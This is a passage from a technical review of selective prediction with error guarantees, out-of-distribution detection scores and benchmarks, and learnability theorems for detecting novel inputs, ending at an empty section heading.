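The method then applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of controlling errors when testing many hypotheses at once. For 100 new reports and a target of 10%, it finds the largest k such that k reports have p-values of at most 0.1 × k/100, and selects those k. The report with a p-value of 0.02 would qualify if at least 20 reports had p-values that low. Doctors would use the selected reports and write the others themselves.

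The guarantee is that, on average, at most 10% of the selected reports are bad. Statisticians call the average proportion of bad reports the false discovery rate. It is closer to the selective risk than err_P is, but it averages over calibration samples and batches, and counts a batch with no selections as having no errors. SGR instead guarantees, with confidence 1 − δ, that one particular threshold has a low error rate in the long run.

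### Requiring a minimum answered share

All of these methods can meet their targets by answering almost nothing. An operator who wants to automate part of a service also needs to know that the system will answer often enough. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) jointly guarantees the selective risk and the share of inputs answered, for inputs from P.

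Even the error guarantee tends to fail under distribution shift. Kotte calibrated thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another in 16 combinations, all with a base error above the target. The error rate still exceeded the target in 14 of them. Adjusting the threshold after each answer didn't help at any of the seven adjustment speeds tested.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, ask when one can guarantee both a selective risk of at most α and an answered share of at least β on inputs from Q. Their procedure uses labelled examples from P and unlabelled inputs from Q, and either certifies a confidence threshold that meets both requirements or certifies none. They assume covariate shift and a cap B on the density ratio, much like the cap L that limits the error rate under Q to L·err_P.

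The unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the answered share, because one only has to count how many pass the threshold. The error rate requires labels, which are available only for P. The procedure therefore weights each labelled example by its density ratio w(x). The selective risk under Q is at most α exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}_P\big[\,w(x)\,g(x)\,(\ell-\alpha)\,\big]\le 0$$

With a target error rate of 10%, each wrong answer adds 0.9 times its weight and each right answer subtracts 0.1 times its weight. At equal weights, nine right answers offset one wrong one.

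Any system can answer only a limited number of inputs at a given error rate α. It would reach this limit by answering inputs in order of increasing error probability until the average error reached α. If β is below the limit by s, the numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples the procedure needs both grow in proportion to 1/s², so halving s quadruples them.

This requires knowing the density ratios. Liu and colleagues prove that if only the cap B is known, and B is at least 2, no amount of data is enough in some cases. Their proof sets both α and β to one half and compares two possible worlds. In both, part of the input space consists of many tiny cells arranged in pairs. The classifier might err on 75% of inputs in one cell of each pair, chosen at random, and on 25% in the other. The two cells are equally likely under P.

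In the bad world, the error-prone cell becomes 1.5 times as common under Q and its partner half as common, so the average error rate across the pair is 62.5%. In the good world, the shift is reversed and the average is 37.5%. To tell the worlds apart, the procedure needs labelled and unlabelled inputs from the same pair. If there are enough pairs, it almost never gets both, so the data look nearly the same in both worlds.

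No threshold meets both requirements in the bad world, so a valid procedure must almost always refuse there. Since it can't reliably distinguish the worlds, it must also refuse at least half the time in the good one, where a suitable threshold exists. Collecting more data doesn't solve the problem, because for any sample size, the same argument applies to worlds with enough cells.

This example requires the density ratio to jump back and forth between neighbouring inputs, and many real shifts are probably smoother. Liu and colleagues' practical version assumes that the ratio is constant within each of several groups of inputs, which the user must define in advance. The procedure estimates each group's ratio by comparing how common the group is in the two samples, and adds a margin for estimation error. If the assumption is wrong, the guarantee can fail without warning. In a simulation where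 the ratio and the error rate varied together within groups, the procedure issued false certificates.

The researchers also audited 1,024 simulated settings, repeating each at least 1,000 times. They compared their procedure with weighted conformal prediction and with a "plug-in" method that treats its estimates as exact.

| Method | Settings certified | Settings with statistically significant violations |
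|---|---|---|
| Known density ratios | 583 | 0 |
| Estimated ratios with a safety margin | 8 | 0 |
| Weighted conformal prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Plug-in estimates | 1,024 | 662 |

Weighted conformal prediction does badly here because it controls an average over all inputs and doesn't guarantee the selective risk or the share of inputs answered. The margin makes the practical version safe when its assumption is true, but nearly useless at these sample sizes. In one setting, the procedure always certified a threshold with 16,384 examples when given the ratios, but needed 1,048,576 when it had to estimate them. Some of that 64-fold increase comes from other differences between the two versions.

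They then tested the procedure on a real shift in reading-comprehension questions, from SQuAD's Wikipedia articles to NewsQA's news stories. The system had to answer at least 60% of the questions, with at most 10% of its answers wrong. The procedure refused in all 2,000 runs, half with the language model Llama-3-8B and half with DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The labels for NewsQA later showed that refusing was right. The researchers estimate that, at a 10% error rate, the first model could have answered only 5% of the questions and the second 21%. With Llama-3-8B, the plug-in method reported success in 99.9% of runs, but about 28% of the answers it let through were wrong. However, a procedure that certifies 8 of 1,024 settings would probably have refused even if the task had been feasible, so this experiment doesn't show that it can distinguish feasible tasks from infeasible ones.

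### Doubt and unfamiliarity

The cap on the density ratio excludes inputs that never occur under P, but Liu and colleagues also consider what happens without the cap. If a share q of deployment inputs comes from a region that P never reaches, there are no labelled examples for testing the system there, and all its answers there could be wrong. Under the requirements in the NewsQA experiment, certification is impossible once q exceeds 46%. When q is 46%, only 54% of inputs are familiar, so to answer 60% of all inputs, the system must take the other 6% from the unknown region. If those answers are all wrong, they already make up a tenth of its answers.

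If q is below 40%, the system could abstain on the whole unknown region and still answer enough, provided it is accurate on the rest. But it would have to recognise which inputs come from that region, and a confidence threshold is the wrong tool for this because confidence measures how far the model's top answer outscores its other candidates. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues acknowledge that agreement between sampled answers cannot expose a mistake when the model is "completely sure" of it.

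More accurate probabilities would not fix this. Suppose each input is a single number x, and the two classes are equally common and follow bell curves centred on −1 and 1, both with standard deviation 1. The correct probability of the second class is then $1/(1+e^{-2x})$. At x = 0 it is 50%, which makes 0 the most doubtful input, even though inputs from P are most concentrated there. At x = 10 it is above 99.9999%, although P almost never produces such a number. A classifier with exactly the right probabilities for P would therefore abstain at 0 and answer confidently at 10, even if the input at 10 belonged to a class it had never seen.

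## What current detectors of unfamiliar inputs measure

A detector satisfies premise 2 only if it flags the inputs on which the original error bound fails. Most current detectors are added to an already trained classifier. They compute a novelty score from numbers the classifier already produces, so they need little extra computation.

Such a classifier first turns an input x into a list of numbers, the features z, often several hundred of them. A final layer then combines the features into one number per class, the logit $\ell_c$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, $p_c = e^{\ell_c}/\sum_j e^{\ell_j}$. Training directly rewards features that help to tell the classifier's own classes apart, but not features that would help to recognise anything else.

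### Six novelty scores

| Score | Formula (higher means more novel) | What makes it high |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | $1-\max_c p_c$ | No class is clearly ahead of the others |
| Energy | $-\log\sum_c e^{\ell_c}$ | All the logits are low |
| Mahalanobis distance | $\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$ | The features are far from the average of every class |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | $\lVert z-z_{(k)}\rVert$ | Few training examples have similar features |
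| Ensemble disagreement | $H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p^{(m)})$ | Separately trained models give different answers |
| Likelihood | $-\log\hat p(x)$ | A model of the reference inputs gives x a low density |

The softmax score depends only on the gaps between logits, while the energy score also depends on how large they are. Logits of 9, 2 and 1 give the top class a probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 4, −3 and −4. The energy score is higher for the second input, where the evidence for every class is weaker.

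In the Mahalanobis distance, $\mu_c$ is the average feature vector of class c and Σ describes how much features usually vary within a class. A deviation of 5 adds 25 to the score in a direction where the standard deviation is 1, but 0.25 where it is 10. The nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example and requires no assumption about the shape of each class.

For an ensemble of M models, H is the entropy of a prediction and $\bar p$ is the average prediction. Disagreement is zero if two models both give "cat" and "dog" 50% each, and at its maximum if one is certain of "cat" and the other of "dog". The average prediction is equally uncertain in both cases. The likelihood score needs a separate generative model, which learns how probable inputs are under P.

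### Features that don't separate new classes

Li and colleagues argue that none of these scores measures whether an input came from a different distribution. A classifier can be used to detect atypical features or uncertainty about the label, but an input from a new source may have typical features and a confidently predicted label.

Their simplest example is a small network trained on photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy. When they showed it dogs, their features overlapped almost entirely with those of cats, because the network had never needed to learn what distinguishes the two. Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of only 0.537, where guessing gives 0.5.

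To see how much of this problem a better score could solve, they trained an "oracle" for four ImageNet classifiers, a linear classifier that learns to separate familiar from unfamiliar images using features of both. Because a real detector has no labelled examples of the inputs it will face, they treat the oracle's AUROC as an upper bound and call the gap between it and 1 irreducible error. The oracle still made mistakes on difficult collections of new classes. However, the bound applies only to linear rules, and a more flexible rule could find differences that a linear one misses.

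Mahalanobis distance performed well below even that upper limit. Li and colleagues used both familiar and unfamiliar images to find the directions in which features varied most, then kept the number of directions that best detected the unfamiliar images. This raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But directions that helped detect one collection of new classes made detection worse on textures and on plants and animals, so someone who has only reference data can't know which directions to keep.

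Scores based on the logits have a different problem, which is that they measure doubt about the label rather than novelty. Many ImageNet photographs contain several objects, so more than one label is reasonable, and the classifiers were much less certain about them than about other familiar images. The scores separated these photographs from images of new classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The classifiers were also as confident about unfamiliar pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, gives a similar example with a network trained on handwritten digits, which was very uncertain about some digits and very confident about some pictures of clothing.

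Li and colleagues tested a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and found that uncertainty scores failed to flag at least 95% of examples from another dataset, SNLI. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because SNLI uses the same three labels for the same task and the model may well have answered many of those examples correctly. The scores failed to detect a new source, but accepting the examples wasn't necessarily a mistake.

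### Larger models, ensembles and sample outliers

Larger models trained on more varied data learn more features, and Li and colleagues agree that this improves detection. But detection improves slowly for new classes that look similar to familiar ones. For the largest model they compared, which was pretrained on internet-scale data, the oracle's irreducible error on one collection of such classes was still above 5%, and the best practical score was well below the oracle.

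They object to ensembles because disagreement between models reflects uncertainty about which model is right. With unlimited reference data, that uncertainty would vanish, but unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They demonstrated this by training a single linear layer to recognise airplanes, dogs and trucks, and estimating the uncertainty in its parameters. Detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as the training set grew.

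The argument is strongest for simple models like this one. With a flexible network, unlimited reference data determine the answers on familiar inputs but can leave several answers possible on others, as in the example of tank type and photograph brightness. Models could then still disagree about a new input, but they are not guaranteed to.

Another method, outlier exposure, adds sample outliers to the training data and penalises confident predictions on them. Li and colleagues found that it improved detection of most new classes they tried, but not of handwritten digits, which looked nothing like the sample outliers. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on familiar classes in altered images. Adding a "something else" class had similar limits. When they trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as "something else", it identified bottles and cans as outliers,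 but not hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Better generative models don't reliably improve detection of unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues fitted a density model to a classifier's features and then deliberately made the fit worse, detection steadily improved.

### Recent benchmark results

Detectors do well when new inputs look very different from familiar ones. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 detection scores on a strong ImageNet classifier, setting thresholds to flag 5% of familiar images. The best score missed only 1.2% of a collection of plant images. On NINCO and ImageNet-OOD, two collections that researchers had checked for stray familiar objects, the best scores missed 16.9% and 18.8%. These figures somewhat overstate performance because Rozumnyi and colleagues picked the best score for each collection after seeing the results.

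Their own collection is much harder. They started from 2,597 ImageNet validation images that an earlier project could not assign to any of the thousand classes, and kept the 655 that annotators agreed belonged to a specific class outside the thousand. One shows a Denison barb, a fish that the original annotators had labelled an electric ray. With the best detection score, the first network missed 65.0% of these images, and a network with 6.7 billion parameters still missed 64.4%. The first network's AUROC was 0.84, so a respectable AUROC can accompany a high miss rate at a particular threshold. The original annotators had mislabelled every image, so the miss rate for typical new classes is probably lower.

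The same researchers also tested models that match images to text. Given only the names of the thousand familiar classes, the best model missed 71.8% of the outside images. Adding thousands of names of similar classes suggested by a language model reduced this to 51.3%. Given the correct names of the outside classes, it missed 6.0%. This agrees with Li and colleagues' result for Mahalanobis distance, which also showed that the features often contain the necessary information but that using it requires knowing what to look for.

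Which score works best also depends on the classifier. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026), in *CORE*, measured these average AUROCs:

| Score | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 | ViT on ImageNet | Swin on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.782 | 0.799 | 0.850 |
| Energy | 0.803 | 0.793 | 0.840 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.663 | 0.772 | 0.879 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 0.815 | 0.448 | 0.836 |

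ResNet-18 is a convolutional network, and ViT and Swin are transformers. Nearest-neighbour distance was the best of these four scores on the first network and worse than guessing on the second. Detection performance also depends on the number of classes. In *Mining the Shadows* (2026), the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance drops from 0.90 with ten classes to 0.69 with a hundred.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, offer a partial explanation. In some trained networks, the features of each class cluster tightly around their average, and the averages line up with the weights of the final layer. Scores based on distances to classes or boundaries tend to do better in these networks. The researchers used eight measurements of this geometry to predict a shortlist of good scores for a new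 convolutional network without any OOD data. Compared with always using the strongest single score, the shortlist cut the gap to the best possible choice by 55% to 80%. But on ImageNet models and transformers, a random shortlist of the same size did about as well.

An operator can't simply adopt the detector that scores best on a benchmark. *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus* (2026) reports tests in 17 domains of detectors built on CLIP, a model that matches images to text. Every detector missed at least 89% of unfamiliar images in its worst domain.

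Yang, Kim and Bahk provide some evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Li and colleagues. They split each feature vector into the part that determines the predicted class's logit and the remainder, which does not affect that logit. Among genuine members of a class, the remainders point in a similar direction. Images that the classifier mistakes for that class tend to have remainders pointing elsewhere. Adding this signal to the energy score raised the average AUROC from 0.806 to 0.849 over five combinations of network and dataset. So classifiers can retain useful information that their training did not require, although the gain is modest.

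Results can be much worse outside image classification. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) tested 15 scores on networks that predict properties of crystals, with groups such as nitrides or cubic crystals as the unfamiliar inputs. Across 264 settings, the median AUROC of every score was within 0.01 of chance. They also trained classifiers on labelled examples of familiar and unfamiliar inputs, much like Li and colleagues' oracle. For two of the five properties, these classifiers reached an average AUROC of 0.60, while the scores averaged 0.52. For the other three, even the classifiers did no better than chance, and a nonlinear version didn't help, because the features had lost the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

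### Classifiers trained on a single domain

In *Domain Feature Collapse*, Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) explain how training can remove such differences. Suppose every training image is an X-ray. Knowing that an image is an X-ray never helps to distinguish one disease from another, so a network that keeps only the information useful for diagnosis will discard it.

They formalise this by splitting an input into domain features $x_d$ and class features $x_y$, which they assume are independent. They model training as minimising

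$$I(x;z)-\beta\, I(z;y)$$

where I is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The first term is a cost for everything the features retain about the input, and the second is a reward for what they reveal about the label y. In a single domain, information about $x_d$ adds to the cost and earns no reward. The best features that still determine the label therefore satisfy $I(x_d;z)=0$, and no score computed from them can detect a change of domain.

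Real networks don't compress this completely, so the theorem describes a tendency. In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on microscope images of colon tissue. Maximum softmax probability missed 38% of handwritten digits and an average of 53% of images from eight unrelated collections. Mahalanobis distance on the same network missed an average of only 12.5%, so the features still held a good deal of information about the domain, and much of the failure came from the softmax score.

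One proposed filter uses a second network, pretrained on varied images, to flag any image whose features are too far from those of the classifier's training images. It passes the rest to an ordinary detector. Across ten single-domain datasets, adding the filter to a nearest-neighbour detector cut the miss rate for images from other domains from 25.8% to 2.5%. For new classes within the same domain, the miss rate stayed at about 64%. The filter would stop a chest X-ray from reaching a colon-tissue classifier, but it would do little to catch an unknown type of colon tissue.

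### Unusual, from a new source, or likely to be mishandled

These experiments conflate three properties of an input. An input is unusual if inputs like it are rare under P. It comes from a new source if something other than P produced it. It is likely to be mishandled if the system will probably get it wrong. Feature distances and likelihoods mostly measure how unusual an input is, benchmarks test whether it comes from a new source, and premise 2 requires knowing whether the system is likely to mishandle it.

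*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) defines a model's scope as the set of inputs it answers correctly, and argues that researchers should judge a monitor by how well it rejects inputs outside this scope. This target is clear, but the measured result still depends on which unfamiliar inputs the tester collects.

Networks often do no worse on data from a new source. In the crystal experiments, their errors were larger on the unfamiliar group in only 153 of the 264 settings. In those 153, the distance-based scores worked better when the error grew more, which is encouraging for premise 2. But when Yu and colleagues used the scores to decide when to abstain, they got only 14% to 37% of the improvement that perfect knowledge of the errors would have given.

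An input can also be, strictly, a draw from P even though the classifier has no correct label for it. This is true of the 655 images in Fi-ImageNet-1k, which came from ImageNet's own validation set and make up 1.3% of it. If a classifier repeats the original annotators' mistake on one of these images, its answer is scored as correct, so a bound computed from those labels would understate the true error rate.

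A method that detects new sources well may detect errors poorly. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did worse at predicting a model's mistakes. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier likewise found that simple probability scores were best at finding misclassified reference images, while other scores were usually better for unfamiliar ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) recommend separate monitors for a system that locates runways during landing. One checks that the aircraft is within its specified operating conditions, another checks for unfamiliar images, and a third checks for signs that the model is failing.

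### Three hard cases

A rare input can still come from the reference distribution P. For example, a dataset of rock photographs that Yang, Kar and colleagues used includes a marble countertop. Such an image doesn't threaten the guarantee, because the average error rate over P already includes it. Flagging it would count as a false alarm, though abstaining may still be sensible if the classifier is unsure. But accepting such outliers requires a higher filter threshold, and in the rock data they pushed it so high that the filter missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Flagging 2% of the training images instead of 1% reduced this to 27.9%.

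**A familiar object in a new style.** Guérin and colleagues brightened test photographs in steps, and a classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. The first step already puts the guarantee at risk because it triples the error rate. Yet a detector that flagged every image at that step would reject four correct answers for each mistake it prevented. Whether flagging is worthwhile depends on how good the fallback is. Detecting a new style from a classifier's outputs also conflicts with good design, since engineers deliberately build classifiers whose outputs change little with style.

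**A new class that shares all the features the model learned.** The network whose only classes are airplane, cat and truck misclassifies every dog, so the guarantee fails and dogs should be flagged. But if a dog and a cat produce the same features, any score computed only from those features is the same for both. If the features of dogs were distributed exactly like those of familiar images, a detector using such a score that flags 5% of familiar images would also flag only 5% of dogs. If 1% of inputs were dogs, the missed dogs alone would add 0.95 percentage points to the error rate.

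Checking the model's internal workings might not help. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) proposes rejecting an input when the features the model relies on are absent, even if the image looks valid and the output is confident. In this example the cat features are present, so the dog would pass. A second network could catch it only if its features distinguished dogs from cats. In Yang, Kar and colleagues' tests, a general-purpose pretrained network used alone missed about 80% of new classes from a familiar domain.

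## When unfamiliar inputs can be recognised from familiar ones alone

Learning theory shows that no method given only inputs from P can satisfy premise 2 for every kind of novelty, however much data it has. A better score might help current detectors miss fewer new classes, but it cannot remove this limit. Some methods come with proofs, each of which assumes something about where novel inputs can occur.

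### The learning problem

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended a 2022 conference paper that set the problem up formally. The learner receives samples from P. In use, a fraction a of the inputs comes from another distribution, U, which the learner never sees, and the rest come from P. Leaving aside the classifier's own mistakes, a detector's risk is

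$$\text{risk}=(1-a)\times\text{false-alarm rate}+a\times\text{miss rate}$$

Accepting every input has risk a and flagging every input has risk 1 − a, so a useful detector must have a risk lower than both. Detection is learnable for a collection of possible pairs (P, U) if a single algorithm's risk approaches the lowest achievable risk on every pair in the collection as its sample grows.

This definition is stricter than premise 2 because every accepted novel input counts as a mistake, even if the system gets it right. The exception is when the novel inputs belong to new classes, because the system always gets those inputs wrong.

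### Distributions that overlap

Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1, and U is uniform between 0.5 and 1.5. An input of 0.7 could have come from either, so no detector is perfect, even if its designer knows both distributions exactly.

The best imperfect detector depends on a. If a is 10%, the best detector accepts everything between 0.5 and 1 and has a risk of 5%. If a is 90%, accepting that range would give a risk of 45%, so the best detector flags it and has a risk of 5%. The samples from P have the same distribution in both cases, so the learner can't tell from them which detector to choose.

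Fang and colleagues turn this into a condition that must hold for every a if detection is to be learnable when a is unknown:

$$\min_h\big[(1-a)\,\text{FA}(h)+a\,\text{miss}(h)\big]=(1-a)\min_h\text{FA}(h)+a\min_h\text{miss}(h)$$

Here h ranges over the available detectors and FA is the false-alarm rate. A detector that accepts everything has a false-alarm rate of zero, and one that flags everything has a miss rate of zero, so the right side is zero. If P and U overlap, the left side is positive for any a between 0 and 1, so the condition fails.

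AUROC does not depend on a, but Fang and colleagues prove similar impossibility results for it. The best ranking of inputs still depends on U. In the bell-curve example from Li and colleagues, the best ranking when novel inputs are centred on 2 is the reverse of the best ranking when they are centred on −2.

### Distributions that don't overlap

Fang and colleagues show that detection is often not learnable even when P and U have disjoint supports, which means, roughly, that no input can come from both. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, it is enough for the class of rules to have a finite VC dimension, which is the size of the largest set of inputs that the rules can split in every possible way. That is not enough here. For detectors built from standard fully connected networks, including those that threshold the softmax or energy score, detection with disjoint supports is learnable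 only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are about $10^{7400}$ possible colour images of 32 by 32 pixels.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) prove a stronger result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, without restricting the form of the detector. Their proof is roughly as follows.

1. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, and suppose the learner stops after n samples.
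2. Now imagine a second world. Someone has cut a gap of width w out of P, moved the missing probability to a point far away, and placed all novel inputs at a single point y inside the gap. The supports are disjoint. If w is tiny, n samples will almost certainly look the same in both worlds.
3. If the learner accepts y with probability p, its risk in the second world is at least about a·p. A learner whose risk never exceeds λ must therefore have p ≤ λ/a, and this applies to every y between 0 and 1.
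4. Back in the first world, the learner then accepts on average at most a share λ/a of familiar inputs. So λ ≥ (1 − a)(1 − λ/a), which rearranges to λ ≥ a(1 − a).

If one input in ten is novel, any detector has a worst-case risk of at least 9%, while accepting every input gives a risk of 10%. If one in a hundred is novel, the figures are 0.99% and 1%. So no detector can give a worthwhile guarantee to a user who knows only that the supports are disjoint.

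The proof also refuted the conjecture, from the 2022 paper by Fang and colleagues, that detection is learnable if the class of detectors has a finite VC dimension and contains a detector that does well on both familiar and novel inputs. The counterexample uses only detectors that each accept every point between 0 and 1 except one, a class with VC dimension 1.

### Assumptions that make detection possible

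Garov and Chaudhuri distinguish two kinds of learnability. Under uniform learnability, one sample size, fixed in advance, is enough for every pair in the collection. Under non-uniform learnability, the learner determines when to stop, and the number of samples may depend on P without any upper limit. The guarantee is equally valid once the learner stops, but no one can know beforehand how many samples it will need.

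| Assumption | Non-uniformly learnable? | Uniformly learnable? |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Known minimum distance between the supports | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, and P or U has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| Disjoint supports, convex familiar region | Not in two or more dimensions | Not in two or more dimensions |
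| Disjoint supports, convex familiar region, and P has a density | Yes | Not in two or more dimensions, even with a known maximum size |

Most of the positive results rely on the maximal zero OOD risk procedure. It accepts an input only if no pair (P, U) in the collection that is consistent with the samples could produce that input as a novel one. If the true pair is in the collection, the procedure never accepts a novel input, so its only mistakes are rejections of familiar inputs.

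### Points on a line with a known gap

Suppose each input is a single number, and the user knows that familiar and novel inputs are always more than 1 apart. The samples from P are 2.0, 2.6 and 5.1. No novel input can lie within 1 of a sample, so the procedure accepts everything from 1.0 to 3.6 and from 4.1 to 6.1. It flags 3.9 because, as far as the user knows, a novel input could lie there. If a further sample is 3.4, the procedure accepts 3.9 as well.

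To find out how many samples this takes, suppose all familiar inputs lie between 0 and 10, and divide that range into ten cells of length 1. A single sample in a cell is enough for the procedure to accept the whole cell. Cells with a probability below ε/10 can together add at most ε to the false-alarm rate, so only the others matter. The chance that n samples all miss a particular one of those is at most $e^{-\varepsilon n/10}$, and the chance that they miss at least one is at most ten times that. Setting this equal to δ gives

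$$n=\frac{10}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{10}{\delta}$$

The user needs about 5,300 samples to be 95% confident that the false-alarm rate is at most 1%. The miss rate is exactly zero. Without the limit of 10, the familiar inputs could be spread over a million cells, and no fixed sample size would be enough.

A smoothness assumption can replace the gap, but the learner then needs more samples. Suppose the density of U changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. It is zero at every familiar input, so it is at most 0.001 within 0.001 of one. A learner that accepts only inputs that close to a sample therefore wrongly accepts at most about 1% of novel inputs. But there are now 10,000 cells, so the same calculation gives a requirement of about 12 million samples. If P has the smooth density instead, familiar inputs are rare near novel ones, and the learner should accept only regions that contain many samples.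 The first method resembles a nearest-neighbour score, and the second resembles a likelihood score.

Assuming that the familiar region is convex gives a different rule. A region is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, so everything between two samples must be familiar. Changing only this assumption and keeping the original three samples, the learner accepts 3.9, which the gap rule flagged, and flags 1.5, which the gap rule accepted.

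The convex rule works well in one dimension but can fail in two. Suppose nearly all familiar inputs lie on the edge of a disc. The smallest convex region around any finite sample touches the edge only at the sampled points, so the detector flags almost every new familiar input. Requiring P to have a density rules out this case, because the edge then has zero probability. But P can still concentrate arbitrarily close to the edge, so no single sample size is enough for every such P.

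The disc also explains an older result about learning from positive examples alone. Valiant remarked in 1984 that one can reasonably discuss the distribution of elephants' attributes, but perhaps not that of non-elephants'. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) explains that the standard algorithm accepts only the points that lie in every candidate region containing all the samples. This algorithm works for every P and U exactly when the class formed by intersecting finitely many candidate regions has a finite VC dimension.

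Rectangles pass this test, so a detector can learn a machine's normal ranges of temperature and pressure if the normal operating region is known to be a rectangle. Half-planes fail because their intersections include polygons with any number of sides, so even a familiar region known to be bounded by one straight line can't be learned from familiar examples alone.

### No free lunch

A known gap helps only if the familiar region isn't too large. Garov and Chaudhuri prove this with a version of the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learner succeeds on every problem. Their theorem applies to any collection of pairs of familiar and novel distributions in which arbitrarily large sets of inputs can be split into familiar and novel in every possible way, and the probabilities can vary freely within each part.

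Suppose the learner will draw 1,000 samples. Take 3,000 inputs, choose 2,000 at random to be familiar and equally likely, and make the other 1,000 novel. After 1,000 samples, at least 1,000 familiar inputs remain unseen, and nothing distinguishes them from the novel ones. Accepting all the unseen inputs costs a, the whole probability of novelty. Flagging them all costs at least (1 − a)/2, because the learner has seen at most half of the familiar inputs. No other rule does better on average, so for some choice of familiar inputs the expected risk is at least

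$$\min\left(a,\;\frac{1-a}{2}\right)$$

If at most a third of inputs are novel, this is no better than accepting everything. The same argument works for any sample size, provided there are three times as many inputs to choose from.

It also shows that the gap in the line example quickly becomes less useful in higher dimensions. Suppose each input consists of ten numbers between 0 and 10, with a known gap of 1 as before. Ten values spaced 1.1 apart along each axis form a grid of ten billion points. All of them are more than 1 apart, so any division of them into familiar and novel satisfies the gap condition. If at most a third of inputs are novel, three billion samples are too few in the worst case to do better than accepting everything. Classifiers often use several hundred features, so a minimum gap is no practical help unless familiar inputs occupy only a tiny part of the space.

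### What the user has to know about novelty

The gap rule requires the size of the gap, which can't be determined from familiar samples. If the user in the line example believes the gap is 1.5 when it is 1, the rule accepts 3.9, where novel inputs can occur. No number of samples from P would reveal the mistake. Underestimating the gap is safe but increases false alarms. The smoothness constants also have to come from outside the data.

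A gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs also depends on how one measures distance. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that separation often appears in the features of a suitably trained network. But a network that gives dogs and cats nearly the same features leaves no usable gap between them, however different the photographs look. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) reports that theorists commonly assume disjoint or barely overlapping supports in some feature space. Garov and Chaudhuri's lower bound implies that disjoint supports alone would not be enough.

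Engineers often introduce their assumptions about unfamiliar inputs through a second dataset. In *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026) observe that developers often tune a detector on an ad hoc collection of OOD examples, which may not resemble what the system later encounters. Their method uses only the network's own training data and outperforms their baselines for detectors with many parameters. This removes the dependence on a badly chosen dataset, but it can't establish where unfamiliar inputs will actually occur.

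A broad enough background sample can do more. In *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples*, Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis (2025) give the learner unlabelled inputs from a background distribution alongside the familiar inputs. In the simplest version, they assume that no set of inputs is more than B times as probable in deployment as in the background. If half the background consists of deployment inputs and the other half is arbitrary, B is 2.

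The learner looks for a region that contains nearly all the familiar samples and as few background inputs as possible. It then repeats the search on the part still in doubt, and accepts only inputs that lie in all the resulting regions. With the background inputs, every class of familiar regions with a finite VC dimension becomes learnable, including half-planes. The number of samples needed grows roughly with the square of B/ε, where ε is the permitted risk. But the user has to know B, which is another cap on a density ratio, and the cap fails if the system receives an input that the background could never have produced.

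### Why detectors succeed on benchmarks

Garov and Chaudhuri think that practical detectors may succeed because real data and benchmarks are more favourable than the theorems assume. The theorems let an adversary choose P and U to defeat the learner, which is not how people build benchmarks. They cite ImageNet and ImageNet-O, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's classes, as an example of geometric separation. Fang and colleagues similarly show that detection is learnable, with suitable detectors and a bounded input space, when novel images differ clearly from familiar ones in both content and style. They warn that it may not be learnable when the two kinds are similar enough to overlap. The benchmark results fit this pattern, since the best scores missed very few plant images but most of the images in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

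This explanation is plausible but incomplete, and Garov and Chaudhuri concede that their positive results generally don't account for success across such varied applications. It also offers little to someone who needs a guarantee. Researchers choose the novel images in a benchmark, so a low miss rate shows that those images were separable from the familiar ones, but not that the next kind will be. Garov and Chaudhuri propose studying average risk over possible novelties instead of the worst case, but that requires a distribution over novelties, which samples from P don't provide either. Fang and colleagues recommend designing different detectors for different settings instead of expecting any one to work universally.

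The missing knowledge is available in some settings. An engineer may know from the physics of a sensor that a fault always shifts its reading by more than a certain amount, and can then use the gap rule with a miss rate of zero. Nobody has a comparable figure for photographs of unknown objects. Garov and Chaudhuri raise the option of giving the detector a batch of unlabelled inputs from deployment, which would carry some information about U.

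## The detector's own guarantee under distribution shift

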